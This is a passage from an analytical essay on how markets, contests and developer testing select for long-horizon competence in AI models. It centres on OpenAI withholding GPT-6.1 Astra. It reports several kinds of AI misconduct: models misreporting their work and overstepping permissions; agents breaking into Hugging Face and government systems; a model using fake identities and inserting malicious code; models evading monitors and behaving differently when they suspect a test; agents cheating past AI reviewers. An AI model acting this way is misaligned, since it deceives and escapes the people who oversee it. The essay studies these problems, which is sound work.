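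Real shops don't have this problem, but they produce results much more slowly than simulations. Andon Labs can run its simulation again the next day with a different model. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office and concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job. Claude sold some goods at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, gives each task to the model six times, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

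P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 10-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour ones.

On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so succeeding half the time overall doesn't mean having an even chance on each task.

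The length of the tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has grown very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published a new version of its measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new measurements, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

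Estimates of the longest time horizons are imprecise. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's older set had few tasks that long. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November version adds much longer tasks. The measured human times are also noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though any reduction from 0 to 60 percent is possible.

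Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

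For selection, the larger gap is that METR's time horizon measures how long the work would take a person and leaves out how long the outcome takes to arrive. METR's older tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would, and a program can then check the work at once. A developer can therefore get feedback on a week-long programming task the same day, whereas a two-minute decision about whom to hire may take a year to judge.

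Models do worse where a program can't check the result. For its update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that led Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it sets for its employees.

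### Paying for a resolved query

Companies that sell AI for customer service have tried to tie the price to results. In 2023, the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents for each query that its agent, Fin, resolved, and nothing for the rest. This looks like an ideal form of selection, because an agent that doesn't solve problems earns no money.

Intercom has counted a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, but also when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor that introduced similar per-resolution pricing in 2024, has waited for 72 hours without activity and then had a language model judge whether the agent had solved the problem. In both cases, the seller's software decides within minutes or days what counts as a resolution.

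A customer who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Suppose one agent receives 1,000 queries and solves 600, while 100 customers give up and the other 300 go to human staff. The seller counts the 100 who gave up as resolved, so it bills for 700 resolutions, or $693. A better agent solves 650 and passes the other 350 to staff, and its seller bills $643.50. The worse agent earns more, and a buyer who compares advertised resolution rates will prefer it, because its rate is 70 percent and the better agent's is 65 percent.

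Many failures also take longer than 72 hours to appear. If an agent promises a refund that never arrives, the customer may complain two weeks later, or say nothing and later not renew a subscription. Payment per resolution therefore mostly rewards ending conversations, unless the contract makes payment depend on later results. Buyers could ask for their money back whenever a customer returns with the same problem within 60 days, though buyers and vendors would then argue about what counts as the same problem.

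### Three explanations for the improvement

AI has become better at forecasting and at running simulated shops. The market may have selected for these skills by rewarding models whose results held up. Alternatively, developers may have trained models on past or simulated cases, or models may have learned general skills from short tasks, such as mathematics and coding, and applied them to long ones.

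Developers can avoid the wait for results by training on past cases. They give the model a question that has already resolved, with only news from before the event, and reward its forecast according to the known outcome. Thousands of results that originally took months to arrive are then available in an afternoon. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) advertises a small forecasting model that can be trained for a customer's field, and reports that it does well alongside much larger models. If independent tests confirm this, it would be good evidence for specialized training, because a small model is unlikely to do this well through general skill alone.

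Forecasting scores can mislead for two reasons. A model trained on last year's newspapers may remember who won an election instead of predicting it. One surprise, such as a war, can also decide hundreds of questions, so there are fewer independent results than questions.

Simulations avoid both problems but may not resemble the real world. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real election. A developer could train AI systems on such replays or on simulated vending machines.

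Metaculus runs its own bots, which help separate the effect of the general model from that of the harness because dozens of models get nearly the same short prompt and a simple news search. In spring 2025, the bot running OpenAI's o3 came second of 96, ahead of almost everyone who had built something more elaborate. The bot running GPT-4o came 82nd, after placing 4th of 55 in summer 2024. Metaculus had barely changed that bot, so most of its fall probably reflects stronger competitors, many of them using newer models.

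By spring 2026, harnesses mattered more. Metaculus reports that, for the first time, none of its simple bots reached the top ten. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' research, reports similar results from the Cup. Among regular participants, the simple bots it lists came 37th of 51 in summer 2025, when a specialized bot won, 23rd of 42 that autumn and 33rd of 54 the next spring. Still, Alexander puts general models only about six months behind specialized forecasters, so the harness explains the specialized forecasters' lead but not most of the progress.

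The effect of the general model could come from skills that carry over or from training on forecasts. The contest results don't show which, and developers seldom publish the full list of tasks they train on. METR has found similar growth in time horizons in several fields outside software, which fits the carry-over explanation, but developers may have trained on tasks from those fields too. The failures on METR's judgment tasks suggest that any skills that carry over do so only in part.

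Selection on late results probably explains little of the jump in forecasting. Between the spring 2025 and spring 2026 contests, when the jump occurred, bot makers got new results from only two seasonal contests. They also have quicker ways to improve their bots. The maker of the winning bot in spring 2025 improved it mostly by reading its reasoning and using his own judgment. He also compared about 35 of its forecasts at a time with those of the Metaculus community, a proxy he could check long before the events happened. Metaculus now also runs a smaller contest every two weeks.

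The contests may also affect the market by letting companies that buy forecasts check how a bot did last season before paying for a skill that takes months to measure. Preseen, which came third in the spring 2026 Cup, can show customers that result. But a bot's maker may have replaced the underlying model since last season, so the record may not reflect how the current bot performs.

A developer could tell the three explanations apart by making two copies of one general model, training only one on past outcomes, and entering both in the next contest with the same harness. The difference between their scores would measure the effect of the training. The untrained copy's lead over an older model that had also never practiced forecasting would be a fair estimate of how much general improvement carries over to forecasting. Measuring market selection would require customer records showing who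 dropped a forecaster after its results came in and what they bought instead.

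## Developers as breeders: the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Prices, contracts and contests act on models that customers can already use, but developers also discard models before release, usually without telling anyone. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, after the model did badly on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

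### What the tests found

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The article gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

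The model's main strength, persistence, may be connected to its faults. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A model that keeps trying when blocked will finish more tasks, but it may also try to get past obstacles that people put there on purpose, such as a password or a request for approval. Persistence and overstepping therefore look like correlated traits.

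OpenAI also discarded less than the word "scrapping" suggests. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. This is a bit like a farmer declining to sell one litter and breeding again from the same parents.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test of multi-step professional work, on which the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is close to the dishonesty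 for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to match the previous release on every measure.

Outside testing also led OpenAI to change the new model. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, received early access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant without OpenAI's separate filters that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, a safeguard against biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test. Variants with the full safeguards had refused all along, so customers would probably not have seen the weakness, but OpenAI corrected it within days.

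### What the decision cost

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. Since OpenAI had planned an October launch, the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks. That is a substantial part of a model's useful life on the gateways, where a model's traffic can halve in six weeks.

The timing was also awkward, because the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, but such promises are easy to make, and he gives no figures for how many kept them.

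Pauses in training may have set OpenAI back more than the cancelled launch did, because they can delay several later models. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, a week before the GPT-6.1 decision, it paused training of its most advanced models again, without setting an end date.

Jackson doubts that the episode was advertising for a dangerously powerful product, partly because investors had been responding badly to talk of unsafe models, but expected cynics to see it that way.

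### Would competition make AI selfish?

The case bears on a dispute about where competition among AI systems leads. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions, which AI models meet. He adds that competing companies and armies will fall behind if they hesitate to hand work and power to AI. He argues that selection typically favors selfish variants, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Kinship and the exchange of favors limit selfishness among people, but AI systems aren't our relatives, and very capable ones may need nothing from us. He concludes that the most successful AIs will probably deceive people and gain power.

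GPT-6.1 Astra had mild forms of the traits that worry him. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that misreported its work, but development produced one. A customer who saw only the finished job and the model's account of it might well have preferred this model to a more honest one.

Boudry and Friederich deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scale, which runs from marginal to fully Darwinian populations. In a fully Darwinian population, offspring closely resemble their parents, small undirected differences are common, and an organism's own traits largely determine how many offspring it leaves. The more that intelligent agents plan the changes and pick the survivors, the further a population is from this standard.

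They think AI development is more like domestication than life in the wild. Farmers rarely breed from a bull that gores its keeper, because under domestication the traits that spread are the ones breeders want. People who build and buy AI have good reason to want it docile and obedient, so even a fiercely competitive market needn't favor selfish AI. This argument requires that breeders want docility and can recognize it.

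Breeders can change temperament. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and within about 40 years most of the foxes in his experiment were eager for human company. But selecting for a trait can also have results that breeders don't want. Bulldogs, for example, often struggle to breathe because breeders favored flat faces.

Breeding can even produce selfishness. Poultry breeders long chose hens by how many eggs each laid, and the resulting hens often pecked their cage mates to death. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages by their combined performance, and deaths fell sharply within a few generations. AI developers could repeat the poultry breeders' mistake if they test agents one at a time but customers run them in teams.

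### Who controls the copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems spread without human control. Hendrycks's conclusion is much more plausible in the ecosystem scenario. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs could become a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely AIs are to go feral, and how well breeding protects people in the meantime.

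On the domestication view, the cycles of variation and selection that Boudry mentions in his reply count as breeding as long as people choose the selection criteria and can stop the process. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 fits this description about as well as any real case could.

Open-weight models are harder to classify because their developers can't recall them, yet a person normally decides to download, alter or run each copy. This is a breeder scenario with hundreds of thousands of breeders, and the least careful one can keep a variant that all the others would reject.

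Some closed models have also got past their developers' controls. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. That is serious, but it doesn't establish a population of models that reproduces without supervision. For that, a model would have to copy its weights to other computers, secure the chips and electricity to run the copies, and keep people from shutting them down.

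OpenAI has since tightened its controls. It lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved models, monitoring of everything its agents do, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it. That evaluation moves selection even earlier than the GPT-6.1 decision. This makes sense for agents that could do damage from inside the company, since cancelling a public launch wouldn't prevent that damage.

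### What a breeder's tests miss

Arithmetic supports the point that Müller and colleagues made in their answer to Boudry, that rare failures are hard to find by watching outward behavior. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that n independent test sessions all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview covered 2,300 sessions, according to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card. An audit of this size would have a 79 percent chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions. In a service with 500 million weekly users who each had one session, the same failure would occur about 50,000 times a week. A developer would need roughly 30,000 test sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

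More test sessions don't help if the model behaves differently in tests. Belyaev's foxes didn't know that an experimenter was grading them, but AI models often raise the possibility of a test in their reasoning. In about 29 percent of the audit's transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic has also reported that recent models suspect a test more often, which makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

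Suppose a developer has 100 variants, of which 20 would overstep their instructions in ordinary use. If 5 of the 20 recognize the tests and behave well in them, testing removes the other 15 and leaves 5 bad variants among 85, or 6 percent. If 15 of the 20 recognize the tests, 15 bad variants remain among 95, or 16 percent. The developer can't use the survivors' scores to tell which case it is in, because every survivor has passed. Testing reduces the share of bad variants in both cases, but all those that remain can recognize the tests. If the developer builds its next models from the survivors, the same tests may catch fewer bad variants.

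But models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. On the day OpenAI's decision became public, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson recounts that in simulations the model created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had said were real. A model might misbehave more in a test if it treats the test as a game, and the results would then overstate the danger.

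Developers can also look beyond a model's outward behavior. They can read its written reasoning, although in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that do this. Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Researchers can also examine activity inside the model. *Overview* reports that such analysis linked positive emotions to more impulsive action in Mythos Preview. These methods reveal more than a cattle breeder could learn from watching a bull, which somewhat weakens the objection from Müller and colleagues. To answer it fully, researchers would need to recognize dangerous patterns before seeing the harm.

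GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests even though its predecessor was already good at noticing evaluations, which is some evidence that tests still work. But a withheld model can only show that tests catch some problems, because no model would be withheld for a problem that tests always miss.

### When breeders compete

Even a developer with perfect tests has to decide how much progress to give up for safety. The equations for correlated traits give a simple answer if persistence and overstepping tend to rise together. Suppose persistence has a heritable standard deviation of 10 points and overstepping one of 5 incidents per thousand tasks, with a correlation of 0.6. Their covariance is then 0.6 × 10 × 5 = 30. If customers reward persistence with a selection gradient of 0.05, and nobody penalizes overstepping, one generation brings

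persistence: 100 × 0.05 = +5 points

overstepping: 30 × 0.05 = +1.5 incidents

To keep overstepping constant, the developer has to select against it with a gradient of −0.06, since 30 × 0.05 − 25 × 0.06 = 0. Persistence then rises by 5 − 30 × 0.06 = 3.2 points instead of 5. The developer has given up 36 percent of its progress, which is the square of the correlation. This holds whatever the other numbers are:

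| Correlation between persistence and overstepping | Progress given up to keep overstepping constant |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

A cautious developer could easily keep up with its rivals at a correlation of 0.3, but would fall behind quickly at 0.9. Hendrycks's worry would then apply to developers themselves, because the market would favor the least cautious ones. Nobody has published the real correlation, and it probably isn't fixed, since developers can train a model to ask permission without making it give up sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but had similar results on most alignment tests, which suggests that the link isn't overwhelming, or at least that the tests don't detect it.

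Competing developers don't all slow down at the same time. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to fall behind. Jackson worries more about Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which he describes as trailing and therefore tempted to ignore safety concerns.

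Still, OpenAI did withhold the model under these conditions. One cautious decision doesn't disprove Hendrycks's argument about long-run tendencies, but it does show that competition leaves developers some freedom. One reason is that a developer that loses customers in October can win them back with another model in November. The danger is greater if caution loses a developer a few customers on every release, because the losses add up.

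Customers may also want some of the caution, since a company that has given an agent access to its accounts doesn't want it to move money without asking. If so, buyers would have valued the extra persistence less than its effect on test scores suggests, at least if they noticed the overstepping.

### Changing what breeders want

The best reply to the worry that competition will corrupt developers is that law, liability and reputation can make them care about faults their customers overlook. If the law requires every developer to keep overstepping constant, and the correlation is 0.6 for each, they all give up 36 percent of their progress and none gains an advantage over the others. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe to release, because he considers it negligent to leave that decision to companies with such strong incentives to have the best model on the market.

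A regulator would still depend on tests, and a model that recognizes a developer's tests may also recognize a government's. But a regulator doesn't lose revenue when a model fails a test. Several independent testers are also likely to find more problems than a single developer would, as SecureBio's results suggest.

Liability can cover harms that no test anticipated, because courts judge what happened. Lawsuits are slow, as the cases over ChatGPT show, but developers, like breeders and unlike natural selection, can look ahead. Suppose withholding a model costs $500 million, while releasing it carries a 5 percent chance of an $18 billion settlement like the one Meta agreed to over harm to children. The expected penalty is $900 million, so a company that cares only about money should withhold the model now, years before anyone could sue. If the company puts the chance at 2 percent, perhaps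 because it doubts that anyone could trace the harm to its model, the expected penalty falls to $360 million and the same reasoning favors release.

Reputation acts faster, but it can only reflect what people know. OpenAI earned some credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, including from Jackson, who otherwise has little faith in the company. He also writes that when its agents accessed Australian government medical data, OpenAI apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. If customers and investors punish a developer for admitting a fault, it has a reason to fix the next one but also to keep quiet about it. A legal duty to report incidents would give developers a stronger reason to disclose them.

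## What the cases show about long-horizon competence

The ten cases differ in who selects and how soon anyone can tell good work from bad. The last column of the table shows what happened to traits the selectors did not measure.

| Case | Who selects | What they see | Outcome delay | Replacement | Traits outside the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated token market | A bankruptcy rule | Tokens used | None | 2 of 20 agents per round | Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% |
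| Hugging Face families | Developers looking for a model to build on | Labels, popularity | Not recorded | Slow, as most go back to the original model | Quirks can spread unchosen |
| Gateways | Software teams | Price, version, early results | Not recorded | Traffic halves in about 6 weeks | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4 | Buyers of cheap tokens | Price | Seconds to months | Second place within 3 months | Unknown |
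| Llama 4 on Arena | Visitors who vote | Appeal of an answer | Minutes or longer | 13 new models in one month | General knowledge did not improve in one experiment |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT's users and OpenAI | Ratings, daily return | Days to years | Update gone in days, model the default for 451 | Flattery increased |
| SWE-bench | Developers | Passed tests | Days to months | New models every few months | Maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches |
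| Coding assistants | Cursor and its customers | Accepted and kept edits | Months | A retrained version in about 5 hours | Code complexity rose by 42% |
| Forecasts and simulated shops | Bot makers and developers | Scores, final balance | Up to 3 months, or a simulated year | About a season | A top-scoring shop agent broke 11 agreements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Alignment tests | Weeks to years | Successor out after 50 days | Unknown, if the tests missed them |

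In the token market, the GPT-4o update and the projects that adopted Cursor, something nobody was selecting for got worse while the selected trait improved, at least for a while. This doesn't always happen, since later Claude models wrote cleaner patches even though SWE-bench's hidden tests didn't measure cleanness.

Several cells are marked "unknown" because few people check how the work held up later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) follows code by AI agents for up to 180 days after a project accepts it, and notes that nearly all the evidence on such code comes from the day of acceptance or earlier. In a survey it cites, 67 percent of more than 200 technology decision-makers said that coding agents write over half of their organization's weekly code.

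Checking agents' work later can change how it compares with people's. *Will It Survive?* (2026) summarizes a study by Sawada and colleagues, who found that agents' code disappeared from projects at about the same rate as people's. The hazard ratio was 1.11, meaning an 11 percent higher rate of removal for agents' code, which could be due to chance. But the agents' code needed more corrections, which a check of survival alone would have missed.

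A result can fail to affect selection because it comes late, but also because nobody checks it, and waiting only helps with the first problem. In the token market, accuracy collapsed even though wrong answers were easy to catch at once. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do worse where people verify the work, but note that in other fields verification is impossible or doesn't happen.

### The argument from competition

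The argument that competition supplies the feedback a single model lacks rests on four premises:

1. AI systems differ in long-horizon competence.
2. Successors inherit part of the difference.
3. Long-run results affect which systems people keep.
4. Enough rounds of selection take place before conditions change.

That systems differ seems safe, since leading models were much further apart on the simulated vending machine than they are on most short tests.

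There is less evidence on heredity, but what exists is encouraging for the argument. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes Claude Opus 4.5 stopping before it had finished large, loosely specified tasks and then reporting them as done. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was significantly better but mostly still had the problem. This is one researcher's experience of two models from one developer, and nobody seems to have measured how heritable long-horizon competence is across a market.

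The claim that results affect which systems people keep is the weakest of the four. The software company that dropped Cursor did so before many of the tool's slower effects could have appeared, and buyers on the gateways often leave a model within weeks. Developers may respond to results better than their customers do. Redwood Research argues that AI companies select among whole training processes according to how the resulting models behave in use, which lets them take account of complaints about models no longer in use. Hammond and colleagues regard training itself as the most salient selection pressure today, and say replacement based on performance after release could become more relevant in future.

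*Economy of Minds* (2026) proves a theorem about a market in which AI agents bid for the right to act. Agents that bid more than their work earns eventually go bankrupt, and as newcomers replace them, the winning bids move towards the value of the best available specialist. The theorem assumes that the rounds repeat the same situation and that payoffs don't drift over time.

The argument depends on stable conditions, which AI markets often lack. Opus 4.6 had a context window of a million tokens, five times that of Opus 4.5, so its tendency to stop early caused much less trouble in practice. If a buyer had spent a year learning to avoid models with that tendency, the lesson would have become less important. Some conditions do last, such as a shop's need to cover its costs, and the argument is stronger for work that changes slowly.

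### When the results are four generations old

Suppose that developers replace a model every three months and its faults appear after twelve. The number of generations that have passed is

n = outcome delay ÷ replacement time = 12 ÷ 3 = 4

By the time a buyer discovers the fault, they are using a model several generations newer than the one that caused it. They can no longer drop the original model, so selection can act only on the developer or the training recipe, and only if the trait has persisted in later models.

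If a developer keeps a fraction p of its difference from its rivals in each generation, then pⁿ of it remains when the results come in. With a delay of twelve months, this gives:

| Difference kept per generation | Replaced every 6 months (n = 2) | Every 3 months (n = 4) | Every 6 to 7 weeks (n = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

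The difference can shrink because the developer changed its recipe or because rivals copied the recipe. If rivals copied it, everyone's models may be good, but buyers gain nothing by choosing one developer over another.

Late results can still arrive often. After the first year, buyers get results for a year-old model every three months, so they can respond to results as often as they respond to new prices, although the information is old. A developer that experiments is worse off than buyers, because it has to change something, wait a year, and only then decide what to change next. Testing many changes in parallel helps, but the developer still can't build on the results until they arrive.

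Meanwhile buyers go on selecting for whatever they can see today, and that also moves long-horizon competence if the two are correlated traits. A rough formula for the change in one generation is

change = ρa + pⁿb

Here a is the gain in the visible short-term trait, ρ is the heritable correlation between that trait and long-horizon competence, and b is the gain that late results would bring if they arrived immediately. All gains are in standard deviations.

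With the invented values a = 0.3, b = 0.1, p = 0.8 and n = 4, the late results contribute 0.8⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.04. If ρ is 0.2, the visible trait adds 0.06, for a total of 0.10. If ρ is −0.2, it subtracts 0.06, and long-horizon competence falls by 0.02 per generation even though buyers punish every late fault they find. In this example, even a weak correlation with the visible trait has a larger effect than the late results.

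Hammond and colleagues call the speed at which users and developers adopt or drop behaviors the "intensity of selection", and consider it crucial for predicting outcomes. More intense selection raises *a*, which makes the sign of ρ matter more. It also tends to shorten replacement times, so late evidence is more out of date when it arrives.

### Ways round the delay

The easiest way to select for a result that appears late is to find an early measure that predicts it. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models and a quick test whose scores correlate at 0.3 with long-horizon competence. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected long-horizon competence is 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The developer would gain the same amount by picking two candidates at random, measuring their long-horizon competence perfectly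 after a year, and keeping the better one.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* reports that agents' contributions already introduce more security weaknesses than people's when a project accepts them, so a scan then could catch some of the later trouble.

However, selecting for work that looks good can destroy the correlation between how good work looks and how good it is. Redwood Research reports that AI systems' ability to make work look good was improving faster than their ability to do good work, especially where the work was hard to check. When it had a second AI review the work, attempts in which the first AI cheated and overstated its results could look better than attempts that had accomplished more. In such cases, a developer who picked the top-rated attempt would be picking one that involved cheating.

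The April 2026 post is based mainly on the use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for unusually hard jobs. Its author gave about a 70 percent chance that these exact problems would greatly diminish within a year, at least for similar work. He also thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) frames the question more abstractly, as whether a learner that succeeds on some proxies it can observe will also succeed on proxies it has not observed. It argues that the field lacks a general theory that makes this relationship precise and yields useful guarantees. For now, someone has to check after a year whether the quick test predicted later performance.

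Developers' reputations can carry late results forward to models that are still on sale. Suppose that 30 percent of the variation in long-horizon competence comes from lasting differences between developers, and the rest is peculiar to each model. The results of one old model then say little about its maker. But if buyers average the results of four, the share of the variation that reflects the developer rises to

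(4 × 0.3) / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 63 percent

With a new model every three months and a delay of twelve, buyers have all four sets of results after 21 months.

One might expect a developer with a good name to start skimping, since nobody would notice for a year. This is less tempting than it sounds. If a lost reputation takes as long to rebuild as it took to lose, the length of the delay cancels out, and skimping pays only when it saves more per month than the good name brings in. (This ignores interest, and it assumes that the developer expects to be around to need its name.)

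The more serious difficulty is that a name can stay the same after the methods behind it have changed. A developer may have changed its base model, its training data and half of its staff during those 21 months without intending to cheat anyone. Buyers would then be paying extra for methods the developer no longer uses.

Buyers who bear the losses have a reason to care about late faults, but they can't tell from their own losses which model to blame. If shops run by model A fail in 5 percent of years and shops run by model B in 7 percent, a shopkeeper whose shop fails under model B has learned almost nothing, because most of those failures would have happened with model A too. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance would require about 2,200 annual results for each model. An insurer might have that many if it recorded which model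 each client used, but a single client never will.

Competition among the firms that buy models could select for long-horizon competence even if no one understood why some firms did better. Firms that kept choosing bad models would shrink and lose customers to firms with better models, much as Alchian described. But if it takes about 6.6 years for half the firms in a population to disappear, about 26 generations of models would pass in that time.

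*Economy of Minds* offers a partial remedy by paying for intermediate steps. Under its "bucket-brigade" rule, each agent pays the agent that acted before it, so useful early work can earn money before the final result is known. Similarly, when a company inspects another firm's software before buying it, messy code lowers the price at the time of sale instead of only causing costs later, provided that the buyer can recognize messy code.

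Simulated and past outcomes are the most attractive option for a developer because they remove the wait. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) helps explain why. Reinforcement learning has methods for rewards that come many steps after an action, such as adding smaller rewards along the way. Slow verification is a different problem because it limits how much data can exist. If each result takes a year to verify, a better algorithm doesn't produce more results, but a simulation that runs through a year in hours does.

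Historical records are much less useful for training an agent that has to act, because they seldom show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Simulations can show this, but only for the simulated world, and a model can score well by exploiting differences between that world and the real one.

Training models on results judged long afterwards also carries a risk. Redwood Research worries that these models could learn to tamper with the evidence in lasting ways. If results are judged after a year instead of an hour, training favors work that holds up for a year, but also excuses that hold up that long.

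### Do measurable goals win?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known case for pessimism in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning, a very powerful form of trial and error, to widen this gap. For example, reducing reported crime would get easier much faster than preventing crime.

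Competition then makes this worse. In the comments on *some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*, a critical post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Christiano explains that organizations with easily measured goals are more successful and so control a growing share of resources. He predicts that measurable goals will become easier to pursue than others, not that competition will become fiercer.

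Ngo's best reply is that this holds only where success is determined by people watching metrics "and not by reality". A firm that pursues revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that pursues sustainable growth, and a firm that maximizes short-term customer retention loses customers in the long run. This applies the earlier argument from competition to companies.

Christiano answers that making money and surviving over the long term are easily measured goals too, and that firms exploit the continuity between these goals and their shorter-term proxies. This seems right, and in saying it he concedes that markets can reward competence over long horizons, at least at making a profit. They can't easily reward a result that nobody can measure at any date, such as whether Bob voted wisely.

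The two also disagree about what models will learn. Ngo expects developers to train them on tasks with quick feedback and then apply the same reasoning skills to tasks with slow feedback. He sees little reason to expect a bias towards whatever is easy to measure on those slower tasks. Christiano agrees about the skills, and thinks a system that predicts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes may well do so over 1,000. But he considers it "completely unclear" whether a system that generalizes to longer horizons will also generalize from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

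The cases fit this distinction fairly well. AI systems improved quickly at forecasting and at running simulated shops, where the result was delayed but was a plain number. Their progress was much less clear in designing evaluations, where people had to judge the work. The dishonest shop agents also show that competence at a measurable long-run goal can be unwelcome.

Another reply is that people notice when optimizing a measure gives absurd results. After George Dantzig invented a fast method for optimizing under constraints in the 1940s, he used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he relied on common sense instead. Christiano accepts that people will fix their measures this way for a while, but expects the systems to become too complex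 for people to correct by reasoning.

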